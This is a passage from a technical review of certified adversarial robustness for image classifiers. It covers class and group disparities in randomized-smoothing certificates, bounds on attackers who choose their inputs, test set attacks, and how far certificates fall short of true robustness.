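2. Calculate how much the largest singular value would change if each entry changed slightly.
3. Train on the images as usual, but add a penalty for each one, weighted by the result of step 2 for its true class and the class it is most easily confused with.

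Jin and colleagues applied this for ten passes to networks others had already trained. They compared it with four methods for evening out robustness between classes, all first developed for adversarial training. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, including those for worst-class adversarial training (WAT), the strongest of the four in this setting.

| Training | Overall, radius 0.25 | Worst class | Overall, radius 0.5 | Worst class | Overall, radius 1.0 | Worst class |
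|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 54.6% | 26% | 41.4% | 14% | 23.4% | 2% |
| Gaussian, then WAT | 54.4% | 32% | 41.0% | 18% | 23.0% | 4% |
| Gaussian, then eigenvalue penalty | 54.6% | 34% | 41.2% | 20% | 23.6% | 4% |
| SmoothAdv | 54.0% | 24% | 45.4% | 12% | 31.0% | 2% |

At a radius of 0.5, the eigenvalue penalty raised worst-class certified accuracy from 14% to 20%, while the average of the other nine classes fell slightly, from 44.4% to 43.6%. The test used only 50 images per class, so the worst class went from seven certified images to ten. At a radius of 1.0, it went from one to two.

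The evidence for the direction of the effect is more convincing than the evidence for its size. The worst-class figure also rose at σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25, at every radius certifiable with those noise levels. When the method started from SmoothAdv, the figure rose from 12% to 18% at a radius of 0.5. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 12% to 18% at a radius of 0.05, while overall certified accuracy rose from 48.6% to 49.2%. The advantage over WAT is less clear, because it is one image at each of the two smaller radii and none at the largest.

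At a radius of 1.0, SmoothAdv certifies 31.0% of images, compared with 23.4% for Gaussian training, but both certify only 2% of their weakest class. The overall gain therefore gives no extra certified protection against an attacker who has a budget of 1.0 and can start from any class.

The eigenvalue penalty makes certified robustness somewhat more equal across classes, but the level is still low. Even with the penalty, 80% of images in the weakest class have no certificate at 0.5.

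### When the attacker's class matters

Worst-class certified accuracy is the right figure for an attacker who can start from any class and will accept any wrong answer, such as someone who only wants to show that a product is unreliable. Many attackers have less choice. Someone who wants to get malware past a detector has to start from a malicious program, because making a harmless program look malicious gains them nothing. Zhang and Evans (2018) made this argument early on in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* and proposed training certified classifiers with a cost for each kind of mistake.

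For a detector, then, the figure that matters is certified accuracy on the inputs it is meant to catch. These inputs are often a small part of the test set, so they have little effect on overall certified accuracy. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, for example, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained smoothed classifiers to label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and measured the share of malignant lesions certified at an l2 radius of 0.5.

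| Training | Overall accuracy | Malignant lesions recognised | Malignant lesions certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82.9% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Margin-CS, their method | 83.2% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

All four classifiers have nearly the same overall accuracy, yet the share of malignant lesions they recognise ranges from under 1% to 41%. The published figures imply that about 17% of the test images were malignant. A classifier that labelled every lesion benign would therefore have a certified accuracy of about 83% overall and 0% on malignant lesions.

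With Gaussian training, the classifier misses 85% of malignant lesions, so someone who wants one to pass as benign can usually submit the photograph unchanged. Even the best method misses 59%. The certificates matter only for the lesions that the classifier recognises, and they cover most of those.

Margin-CS adds a penalty for correctly classified images whose estimated radius is positive but below a threshold. A developer can set a higher threshold for the class that needs protection.

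On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues chose one weak class to protect and raised its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 22.3% with Gaussian training to 54.8%. Overall accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.5%. Giving the class more weight in Gaussian training, without the new penalty, achieved most of the class's gain, reaching 50.6%, but lowered overall accuracy to 64.2%. When they protected several weak classes at once, the gain was smaller, from 29.3% to 46.8%.

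The overall accuracy in these experiments counts any image with a positive radius. It could stay the same while radii in the other classes shrank, so it doesn't show whether protecting one class makes another easier to attack. This is a minor concern for a detector, whose attacker cannot switch classes, but a serious one where the attacker can, because the next weakest class then becomes the best place to start.

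The attacker may also need one particular wrong class. Suppose the right class gets 60% of the votes on an image, the runner-up gets 30%, and the class the attacker wants gets 2%. At σ = 0.5, the usual certified radius is 0.13. Xin and colleagues use the two-class bound with the wanted class in place of the runner-up, which gives a radius of 0.58. A change of 0.5 might therefore make the classifier choose the runner-up, but it cannot make it choose the class the attacker wants.

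For one such pair of classes on CIFAR-10, Gaussian training yielded certificates at 0.5 against the specified mistake for 50.4% of images, and Margin-CS did so for 92.4%. These figures are much higher than ordinary certified accuracy because other mistakes don't count against the classifier. This kind of certificate has no advantage over an ordinary one for a detector with only two classes, because each image has only one possible wrong answer.

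Progress on larger networks has made these methods more practical. Zhang and Evans's method used a form of bound propagation and worked only for small networks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, it certified 92.4% of images against one chosen mistake, with an overall accuracy of 61.2%. Margin-CS certified 93.5%, with an overall accuracy of 80.9%.

### Weak groups inside and across classes

Robustness can also differ between groups that are not classes. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "robustness bias" for cases where a group's members lie much closer to the classifier's decision boundary, or much farther from it, than everyone else. In its constructed example, a classifier labels every point in two classes correctly. Each class contains round points and crosses, and an attacker with a fixed budget can push 70% of the round points across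 the boundary but only 30% of the crosses. If both kinds are equally common in each class, a table of robustness by class would show no difference.

They then tested real networks that sorted faces into five age ranges, using UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled by age, gender and race. Measured by randomized smoothing, robustness was lower for faces labelled black than for the rest in every network tested, and higher for faces labelled Asian. In one example, an l2 change of 0.5 altered the age range predicted for a black woman, but one of the same size did not alter the prediction for a white man.

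In every network, the 40 to 60 age range was less robust than the rest and the 0 to 15 range was more robust. The overall figure would therefore understate the protection against a child trying to pass as an adult. The 15 to 25 and over-60 ranges were more robust in some networks and less robust in others, so these differences depend on the network as well as the photographs.

Measured differences between groups also depend on how robustness is measured. Nanda and colleagues compared areas under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which amounts to comparing each group's ACR and is just as sensitive to a few large radii. They tested whether smoothing correctly identified groups as more or less robust than the rest, using 151 groups in five datasets and a linear classifier for which they could calculate the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing gave the same answer as the exact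 calculation for 101 groups (67%), while two standard attacks each did so for 125 (83%).

For larger networks, smoothing and the attacks agreed in about 73% of cases on UTKFace but only 54% on CIFAR-100, little better than chance. Nanda and colleagues point out that disagreement is partly to be expected, because the attacks target the original network while the certificates apply to its smoothed version. The disagreement means that a group with small certified radii is not always the easiest to attack, and that an audit of a smoothed system should measure the smoothed system.

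Dividing the test set more finely can reveal weaker groups, and the finest division is into single images. Even strong classes contain weak images. In the results of Mohapatra and colleagues at σ = 1.0, the classifier failed on 27% of images in its best class before any attack. Making the classes equal would not remove such images. If every class in the first example had a certified accuracy of 41.4%, an attacker confined to one class could still choose from the 58.6% of its images that were uncertified at a budget of 0.5.

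## What the average guarantees once the attacker chooses the input

Certified accuracy directly limits how often an attacker can succeed on a randomly drawn input. An attacker with some choice of starting input can succeed more often, and the guarantee weakens as that choice grows.

### Who picks the starting point

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether the attacker chooses which input to change or receives one drawn at random from the data. Researchers studying spam filters had already made this distinction, between a spammer who wants to get any message through and one who needs to get a particular message through.

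Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small perturbations assumed the input was drawn at random. These papers usually measure the probability that the worst perturbation within ε of a random input causes an error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an expectation over the data, not a worst-case guarantee, because only the perturbation is worst-case.

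Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls such metrics "expectimax" because they take an expectation over starting points and a maximum over perturbations. He counts certified defences, including randomized smoothing, among the methods that improve an expectimax metric. A certificate replaces an attack's estimate of the maximum with a proof, but averaging certificates over a test set still treats the starting point as random.

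Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who alters stop signs to make self-driving cars crash. If any crash will do, the attacker can pick whichever stop sign in the world is easiest to exploit. An attacker who wants a crash at one particular intersection has to use the sign that stands there. The same classifier, with the same certified accuracy, therefore gives less protection against the first attacker than against the second. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) makes a similar distinction when measuring the effort attacks take, between attackers who take starting images at random and those who choose which to try first.

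All the bounds below assume that the attacker stays within ε, but Gilmer and colleagues doubt that real attackers do. They looked for a real system whose attackers needed changes that nobody could notice, and found none. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing, for instance, crop the picture or re-film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. A certificate for small changes does not protect against such attackers, whoever picks the starting input.

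### The test set attack

The simplest way to exploit a choice of inputs is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified natural inputs and relies on the classifier to get some of them wrong. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a version in which the attacker searches for one input that the classifier gets wrong and then sends it repeatedly.

If a classifier's error rate is r, an attacker needs 1/r trials on average to find a mistake. Goodfellow considers a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker finds a misclassified image after about 50 trials and submits it every time after that, so the classifier is wrong on about 99.5% of the submissions. Limiting the attacker to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000. An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer would have to search longer,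 about 500 trials by Goodfellow's rough rule of dividing the error rate by the number of classes.

The attack requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog. Some had simply photographed ordinary objects, such as a granola bar or a traffic cone.

Many defences against perturbations make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on natural inputs, and this is still true of recent models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks trained to withstand attacks with undefended reference networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks in its main comparison have natural accuracies of 82% to 94%, while the reference reaches 99.44%. The robust networks are therefore roughly 10 to 30 times as likely as the reference to misclassify a random test image.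 On ImageNet, the robust networks reach 50% to 84% and the reference 93.58%. These robust networks have no certificates, but certified networks show a similar loss of natural accuracy.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that we should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure. They also argue that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors occupy a larger volume of the input space. Co-author Ian Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes his alternative view.

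In that view, security depends on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models, and the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For example, the set of inputs that a simple gradient attack can produce has zero volume, but it very probably includes an error for most undefended networks. Goodfellow also objects that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use a model. Since it is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are, a developer should estimate how often attacks will occur and weight the two kinds of accuracy accordingly. In his example, one robust ImageNet network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs.

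Both sides accept that natural errors give an attacker something to use, so their disagreement is narrower than it looks. A year later, Goodfellow put more weight on the test set attack than his co-authors had. He argued that reducing the error rate does not stop an attacker who can repeat a mistake, because the attacker will eventually find one at any rate above zero. He recommended models that keep changing while in use. For example, a model could decline to answer a repeated input, although an attacker with a copy of the model could get round this by collecting many different mistakes in advance.

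### Choosing among k candidates

Let C be the certified accuracy at ε, measured on inputs like those the attacker will use. An attacker who receives one random input gets a certified one with probability C, and no permitted change can then cause an error. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 − C. The probability may be lower, because some uncertified inputs may also have no permitted change that causes an error.

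Now suppose the attacker can examine k random inputs before choosing one. The attacker has no uncertified input to choose only if all k have certificates. For independent draws, this happens with probability C^k, so:

chance of success ≤ 1 − C^k

With C = 70% and k = 10, the bound is 97%. The table gives it for other values.

| Certified accuracy | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
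|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the bound at 5% against an attacker with 100 candidates, certified accuracy would have to be 99.95%.

Here k counts every candidate an attacker examines, including those never submitted to the live system. Someone who owns a copy of the classifier can examine a thousand images at home and submit one. Goodfellow gives the example of a face recognition system at the entrance to a secure building. An intruder who tests disguises at the door risks arrest each time, but one who buys the same commercial system can test them in private. Limits on queries and bans after failed attempts reduce k only if the attacker has no other way to examine candidates.

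Sometimes the candidate pool is a group of people. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group whose faces are all on a list of people banned from an area, and who want to get any one member inside. For a group of ten, k = 10. If C is 70%, each member has at most a 30% chance of having an uncertified face, but the group has a 97% chance of including at least one member who does.

The formula requires independent draws. Ten consecutive frames of a video are so alike that they may all have certificates or all lack them, so the chance of finding an uncertified one can be close to 1 − C. Drawing different images from a small collection makes the chance higher than the formula gives. If seven of ten images have certificates, examining any eight is certain to turn up one without. A cruder upper bound, k(1 − C), holds however the candidates are related. For C = 99% and k = 10, it is 10%, close to the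 exact figure for independent draws, but for k = 100 it reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

The bound also assumes that the attacker can tell which candidates are weak and that every uncertified input will break. Neither assumption is needed for misclassified inputs, because the attacker can see that the answer is wrong and doesn't need to alter the input. An attacker who can examine k candidates and will accept any error therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − (1 − r)^k, where r is again the error rate on natural inputs.

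The best CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt misclassifies 7.3% of test images and certifies 55.8% at a budget of 0.42. With one random image, an attacker's chance of success is between 7.3% and 44.2%. With ten, it is between 53% and 99.7%, and with fifty, it is at least 97%. The range is wide at ten images because the certificates alone don't establish how many of the correctly classified but uncertified images will break, but at fifty this uncertainty hardly affects the result.

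### The quantile that matters

The same calculation gives the radius of the weakest candidate. If C(ρ) is the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least ρ, then the weakest of k candidates reaches ρ with probability C(ρ)^k. Setting this probability to one half gives the weakest candidate's median radius. It is the quantile of the radius distribution at 1 − 2^(−1/k), or roughly 0.69/k. For ten candidates, 6.7% of inputs have a smaller radius than this, and for a hundred, 0.7% do. A training method that raises only the radii above the distribution's median does not change the median radius of the attacker's weakest candidate in either case.

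Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply similar reasoning to prompts. They measure how likely each prompt is to elicit a harmful answer, and forecast the riskiest of n random prompts from the level that one prompt in n exceeds (the 99th percentile for 100 prompts). The equivalent for radii is the level that one input in k falls below. The weakest of k candidates falls below that level about 63% of the time.

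For current classifiers, these quantiles are usually zero, because the share of misclassified inputs is larger than 0.69/k even when k is small. For example, the certified classifier GENELLIPS (*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, 2026) correctly classifies 90.14% of CIFAR-10 images. HyCAS, another certified classifier (*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, 2026), correctly classifies 85.4% of images on CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on ImageNet. The last column of the table is the smallest pool that is more likely than not to contain a misclassified image.

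| Classifier | Test set | Error rate | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended reference in *VanillaBench* | CIFAR-10 | 0.6% | 124 |
| LipNeXt, best version | CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 10 |
| GENELLIPS | CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 7 |
| HyCAS | CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 5 |
| Undefended reference in *VanillaBench* | ImageNet | 6.4% | 11 |
| HyCAS | ImageNet | 27.7% | 3 |

Naturally misclassified images make up a smaller share of the uncertified images as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.25, GENELLIPS certifies 84.5% of images, and almost two thirds of the rest are misclassified. At 1.0, it certifies 40.5%, and a sixth of the rest are misclassified. Misclassified images remain the attacker's best choice at every budget.

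A larger network can be safer against an attacker who submits unchanged images but have a slightly weaker guarantee against perturbed ones. Hu and colleagues trained two sizes of LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 without extra images. The version with 64 million parameters misclassified 18.5% of images and left 54.1% uncertified against perturbations of 0.42. The version with 256 million parameters misclassified 15.0% and left 56.7% uncertified.

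Natural errors help an attacker only if they are the kind the attacker wants. For a malware detector, both the error rate and certified accuracy must therefore be measured on malicious programs alone.

Letting attackers select images also changes the calculation in Goodfellow's dissent. GENELLIPS certifies 78.2% of images at a budget of 0.5, while an undefended network has 99.44% accuracy but fails under every attack. If attackers receive random images, GENELLIPS is sure to make fewer errors overall once attacks make up more than about 11% of inputs. If each attacker can examine ten candidates, that threshold rises to about 52%. If attackers can choose any image, the certificates are no reason to prefer GENELLIPS at any rate of attack, and it makes more mistakes on images from non-attackers. The true thresholds may be lower if uncertified images are hard to break.

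### Choosing a group of inputs

An attacker may know only that some kind of input tends to be weak, and pick at random among inputs of that kind. Suppose the kind makes up a share a of all inputs. In the worst case for the defender, it contains as many of the uncertified inputs as will fit. Uncertified inputs make up 1 − C of the total, so they can fill at most (1 − C)/a of the group. Certified accuracy within the group can therefore fall to:

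max(0, 1 − (1 − C)/a)

With C = 70%, certified accuracy can be as low as 40% on a group containing half of all inputs, and zero on a group containing 30% of them.

Statisticians use the same quantity to study how badly a model can perform on part of a population. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train models to do well on every subpopulation above a minimum size, without specifying the subpopulations in advance. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) test finished models by the same standard.

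Both rely on a result about conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst fraction *a* of outcomes. The result is that this measure equals the highest average loss in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction *a* of the whole. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose investments that keep the measure low. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to losses that take only discrete values. This covers certification, where the loss is 0 for a certified input and 1 for an uncertified one.

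*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that when every loss is 0 or 1, the measure equals the smaller of 1 and the average loss divided by a. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy can be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 10% of the data. Counting uncertified inputs instead of errors gives the bound above.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on this measure to improve the worst group achieves nothing beyond training for the average. The measure depends only on the average, so the classifier with the best average also has the best worst case. Two classifiers with the same certified accuracy likewise get the same bound, even if one has a weak group that is easy to recognise and the other has weak inputs scattered at random. Distinguishing between them requires measurements on actual groups.

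The conclusion does not apply to a system that picks one of several models at random for each input. In Zhai and colleagues' example, five models each have 90% accuracy and at least four of them are right on every input, so no group of inputs has an error rate above 20%. This helps against an attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker who can submit the same weak input five times has a 67% chance of causing at least one error. Randomized smoothing does not have this benefit because, although its noise is random, the ideal smoothed classifier gives every input a fixed answer.

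Li and colleagues also use the bound to find how large a subpopulation must be before its performance is sure to be acceptable. If a developer wants at least 90% certified accuracy in every group, the bound guarantees this only for groups that make up at least 10% of all inputs when C is 99%, or at least 50% when C is 95%. In their data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, covering patients of every race aged 50 or over means allowing for groups as small as 5%. For groups of that size, the average guarantees nothing unless C is above 95%.

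These bounds let the attacker form a group by picking out individual failures, which may be unrealistic. Duchi and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that give extra weight to whichever examples happened to have high losses. Those examples may have high losses by chance and share no feature that would identify them in advance. Duchi and colleagues prefer groups defined by features of the input. In an attack, the attacker must be able to recognise those features, such as an image's class or lighting.

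The bound is more pessimistic for some measured groups than for others. Jin and colleagues report an overall certified accuracy of 41.4% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. That average would allow a group containing a tenth of the images to have no certificates at all, but the weakest actual class still had 14%. The bound was much closer for the weakest of Xin and colleagues' skin-lesion classifiers. By the same arithmetic, that classifier's plain accuracy would allow it to miss virtually every malignant lesion, and it recognised under 1% of them.

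### Choosing any input

An attacker who can use any input will pick one that isn't certified. Certified accuracy below 100% therefore puts no limit on the attacker's chance of success. A classifier that certifies 9,999 of 10,000 images has a certified accuracy of 99.99%, but the attacker can choose the one image it doesn't certify.

Goodfellow describes an attacker with almost this much freedom, who wants to spread a faked image to damage a political cause. Even if a detector catches 99% of fakes, the attacker can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass. Many different images would do the damage, and the attacker needs only one to get through. The detector's approval could even make that image more credible than it would be without a detector.

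*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) turned this standard into a contest. Defenders were asked to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. It had to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. Attackers received the complete model and could submit any image that human judges unanimously agreed was a bird or a bicycle. A single confident error would break the defence, whatever its average accuracy. The organisers offered the main prize for a defence that remained unbroken for 90 days.

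Certifying every natural input is possible only if the classes are far enough apart. If two inputs from different classes are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so certifying both would require the classifier to assign that point two different labels. At least one must therefore be uncertified, however good the training method. Brown and colleagues avoided the hardest cases by excluding ambiguous images, but real applications often can't exclude them.

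### Where the average is the right figure

Certified accuracy is the right figure when the concern is the total harm from many attackers, each of whom has to use one particular input. Gilmer and colleagues give two examples of attackers who can't switch to an easier input. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get that match past a copyright filter, and someone who posts an intimate picture to harass a person has to use a picture of that person.

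If 1,000 people each try to get one such picture past a filter with a certified accuracy of 70%, the expected number who succeed is at most 300. Raising certified accuracy to 80% lowers the limit to 200. These limits hold even if the pictures resemble one another, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. A social media company could reasonably compare two filters this way, as long as it measures certified accuracy on pictures like these and not on a general test set.

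The average also has some value at the entrance to a secure building. Goodfellow argues that a low average error rate will deter intruders who have to test their disguises at the door. Even if they can test in private, a low rate limits the share of people whose faces they could use, so the organisation behind the attack would have to recruit someone with both a suitable face and the skills for the mission. He regards this as a mitigating factor, not a complete defence.

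Attackers can also select themselves. If the people with exploitable faces find out and only they go to the building, most attempts will succeed even if C is high. The average over the population would still be correct, but it would not describe the people who attack.

The average is also not enough if a single success anywhere would be a disaster. With C = 99% and 100 attackers who each have to use their own input, the expected number of successes is at most one, but the chance of at least one can still be 63%, the same as for one attacker who examines 100 candidates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it gives one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one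 on any given day is 63%.

The table lists the bounds for two levels of certified accuracy. Each figure is the highest possible chance that the attacker's starting point is uncertified.

| The attacker's choice | Example | Bound | C = 70% | C = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: one random input | Harasser who must use one person's picture | 1 − C | 30% | 1% |
| Best of 10 candidates | Any one of ten banned people | 1 − C^10 | 97% | 10% |
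| Best of 100 candidates | Intruder with a private copy of the system | 1 − C^100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| Random input from a group with half of all inputs | Attacker who knows a broad weak category | (1 − C)/0.5 | 60% | 2% |
| Random input from a group with 30% of all inputs | Attacker who knows a narrower one | (1 − C)/0.3, at most 1 | 100% | 3% |
| Any input | Maker of political fakes | None unless C = 100% | 100% | 100% |

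## Whether weakly certified inputs can be broken and found

The bounds on an attacker who chooses the starting point assume that every uncertified input can be broken, meaning that some change within ε makes the classifier wrong, and that the attacker can identify these inputs. If few uncertified inputs can be broken, or if the attacker cannot tell them from the rest, choosing the starting point helps the attacker much less than the bounds allow.

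### How many uncertified inputs break

Sun and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian training and σ = 0.25 classifies 81.3% of test images correctly and certifies 50.0% at a radius of 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 therefore faces three groups of images.

| Group | Share of images | Can the attacker cause an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or abstained | 18.7% | Yes, with the unchanged image |
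| Correct, radius below 0.5 | 31.3% | Unknown |
| Correct, radius of at least 0.5 | 50.0% | No |

If an abstention counts as an error, the attacker can exploit between 18.7% and 50.0% of the images. The exact share depends on how many images in the middle group break. If half do, it is about 34%. The middle group ranges from 10% to 37% of images among the classifiers in the first table of results.

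Attacking the middle group narrows the range, because every image that breaks moves from unknown to vulnerable. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and accuracy under an actual attack as an upper bound. The gap between them consists of images that have no certificate but that the attack did not break. A stronger attack or a tighter proof can shrink this gap.

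The comparison also tests the certificates. If accuracy under attack fell below certified accuracy, at least one image would be both certified and broken, so the proof or the code must contain a mistake. The 2025 paper ran this check with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and accuracy under attack stayed above certified accuracy at every budget.

### How far smoothing certificates fall short

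A smoothing radius holds even for the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat decision boundary. The radius is exact if the boundary is flat, but for a neural network it is usually smaller than the true robust radius.

To measure the shortfall, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they looked for changes of up to 1.5R and up to 2R that would alter the classifier's answer. They succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5R and 53% at 2R. The true shares are probably higher, because the attack was weak. It tried to increase the base classifier's average loss on noisy copies, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledged is not quite the same as making a wrong class win the vote.

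*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a stronger attack on smoothed classifiers. The attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction.

| Test set | σ | Images broken | Typical size of the change, relative to the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 1.56 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 1.56 times |
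| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 2.27 times |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 2.57 times |

The last column leaves out images that the attack failed to break, and those may well be the ones whose predictions hold furthest beyond their certified radii. On the other hand, no attack is sure to find the smallest change that breaks an image. Cullen and colleagues also accepted a change only if the wrong answer had a positive certified radius too, which makes the changes slightly larger than necessary.

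The CIFAR-10 ratio gives a rough estimate for the classifier with 50.0% certified accuracy. If an image with radius R breaks at 1.56R, a budget of 0.5 breaks every image with a radius below 0.32. If the radii in the middle group are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, that is 64% of the group, and the attacker can exploit about 39% of all images. The estimate applies one ratio to every image, and that ratio is taken from classifiers with more noise, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. Still, the estimate suggests that the true figure lies well inside the range.

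Some of the shortfall comes from the certifier's choice of formula. The two-class bound described earlier can recover part of it, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reports that this helps most at high σ, where noise spreads the votes over many classes. A certifier can also count votes under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers and gives a larger radius. Neither method changes the classifier, so an image can gain a certificate without becoming harder to attack.

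### Networks small enough for exact verification

For small networks, an exact verifier can determine whether each image in the middle group can be broken. Bosman and colleagues used one to find the true robust radius of MNIST images, so in their data every correctly classified image without a certificate at ε can be broken at ε, to within the spacing of their search.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) come close to this on harder test sets in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained seven-layer networks to be easy to certify, then ran both AutoAttack and an exact verifier, which may run out of time before it determines whether an image is robust. Their budgets are in l∞ distance and so are not comparable with the l2 budgets above.

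| Test set | Budget (l∞) | Wrong without a change | Broken by the attack | Unbroken but uncertified | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.75% | 0.70% | 0.02% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 4.21% | 0.66% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 20.79% | 10.82% | 3.31% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.31% | 17.00% | 0.85% | 35.84% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 59.94% | 8.92% | 2.95% | 28.19% |

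In every row, the attack broke at least three quarters of the images that the network classified correctly but the verifier did not certify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it broke 95% of them. For these networks, a missing certificate is a good sign that an attack can break the image. The share of vulnerable images is therefore known to within a narrow range, such as 31.6% to 34.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

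The result depends on how the network was trained. Each network learned partly from a teacher, a network of the same design that had trained on attacked images but not for certification. The CIFAR-10 teacher for the 2/255 budget classifies 88.67% of images correctly without an attack and 72.41% under attack, both higher than its student. Yet the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Judged by certificates alone, all of the teacher's images might be vulnerable, but only 27.6% were either misclassified already or broken by the attack. Because practically all of the teacher's images lack certificates, an attacker could not use missing certificates to find the weak ones.

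Two classifiers can also rank in opposite orders on certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Melis and colleagues trained a second network with an earlier method, CC-DIST, using the same teacher and verifier. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the CC-DIST network had 69.97% accuracy under attack and 59.80% certified accuracy, compared with 68.38% and 65.20% for their own method in that comparison. Between 30.0% and 40.2% of images are therefore vulnerable for the CC-DIST network, and between 31.6% and 34.8% for theirs. Because these ranges overlap, it is unknown which network has fewer vulnerable images.

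Smoothing certificates appear to be much looser than these, so a missing smoothing certificate at ε is weaker evidence that an image breaks.

### Whether the same inputs are weak for different models

An attacker who cannot examine the target may still find its weak inputs by studying other models, if the same inputs are weak for the target and those models. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, tested this with four image networks, none trained to withstand attacks. For each network, they found the smallest change to each image that altered the network's answer, and called the image attackable if that change was below 0.05 in l∞ distance. They trained a small detector on three networks and had it predict which new images would be attackable for the fourth.

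The detector's predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are weak with the share of weak images that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The table compares the detector with two simpler rules that flag the images on which networks are least confident.

| How the attacker picks weak images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the other three networks | 0.683 | 0.874 |
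| Average confidence of the other three networks | 0.681 | 0.851 |
| The target's own confidence | 0.693 | 0.845 |

An attacker who has never queried the target finds weak images about as well as one who can read its confidence. But the F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a high F1 is easy to get when weak images are common. If half of the images are weak, flagging every image scores 0.67.

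Better evidence that networks share their weaknesses comes from the images that are weak for the fourth network but for none of the other three. On CIFAR-10, no method scored above 0.010 at finding these images, and the lowest score was 0.006. Raina and Gales report the best score over all possible thresholds, including the one that flags every image, so a score of 0.006 means that such images make up at most about 0.3% of the test set. If half of the images were weak for each network, independently of the other networks, the share would be about 6%. On CIFAR-100, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.9%.

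The ranking of images also depends little on the attack. Raina and Gales ranked images by the smallest change that a simple one-step attack needed, and compared this with the rankings from five other attacks on the same network. The rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical, were between 0.82 and 0.95. An attacker can therefore use an attack that takes little compute to find images that will be weak against a better one. Because the comparison covers only one network, it is not evidence that different networks share weak images.

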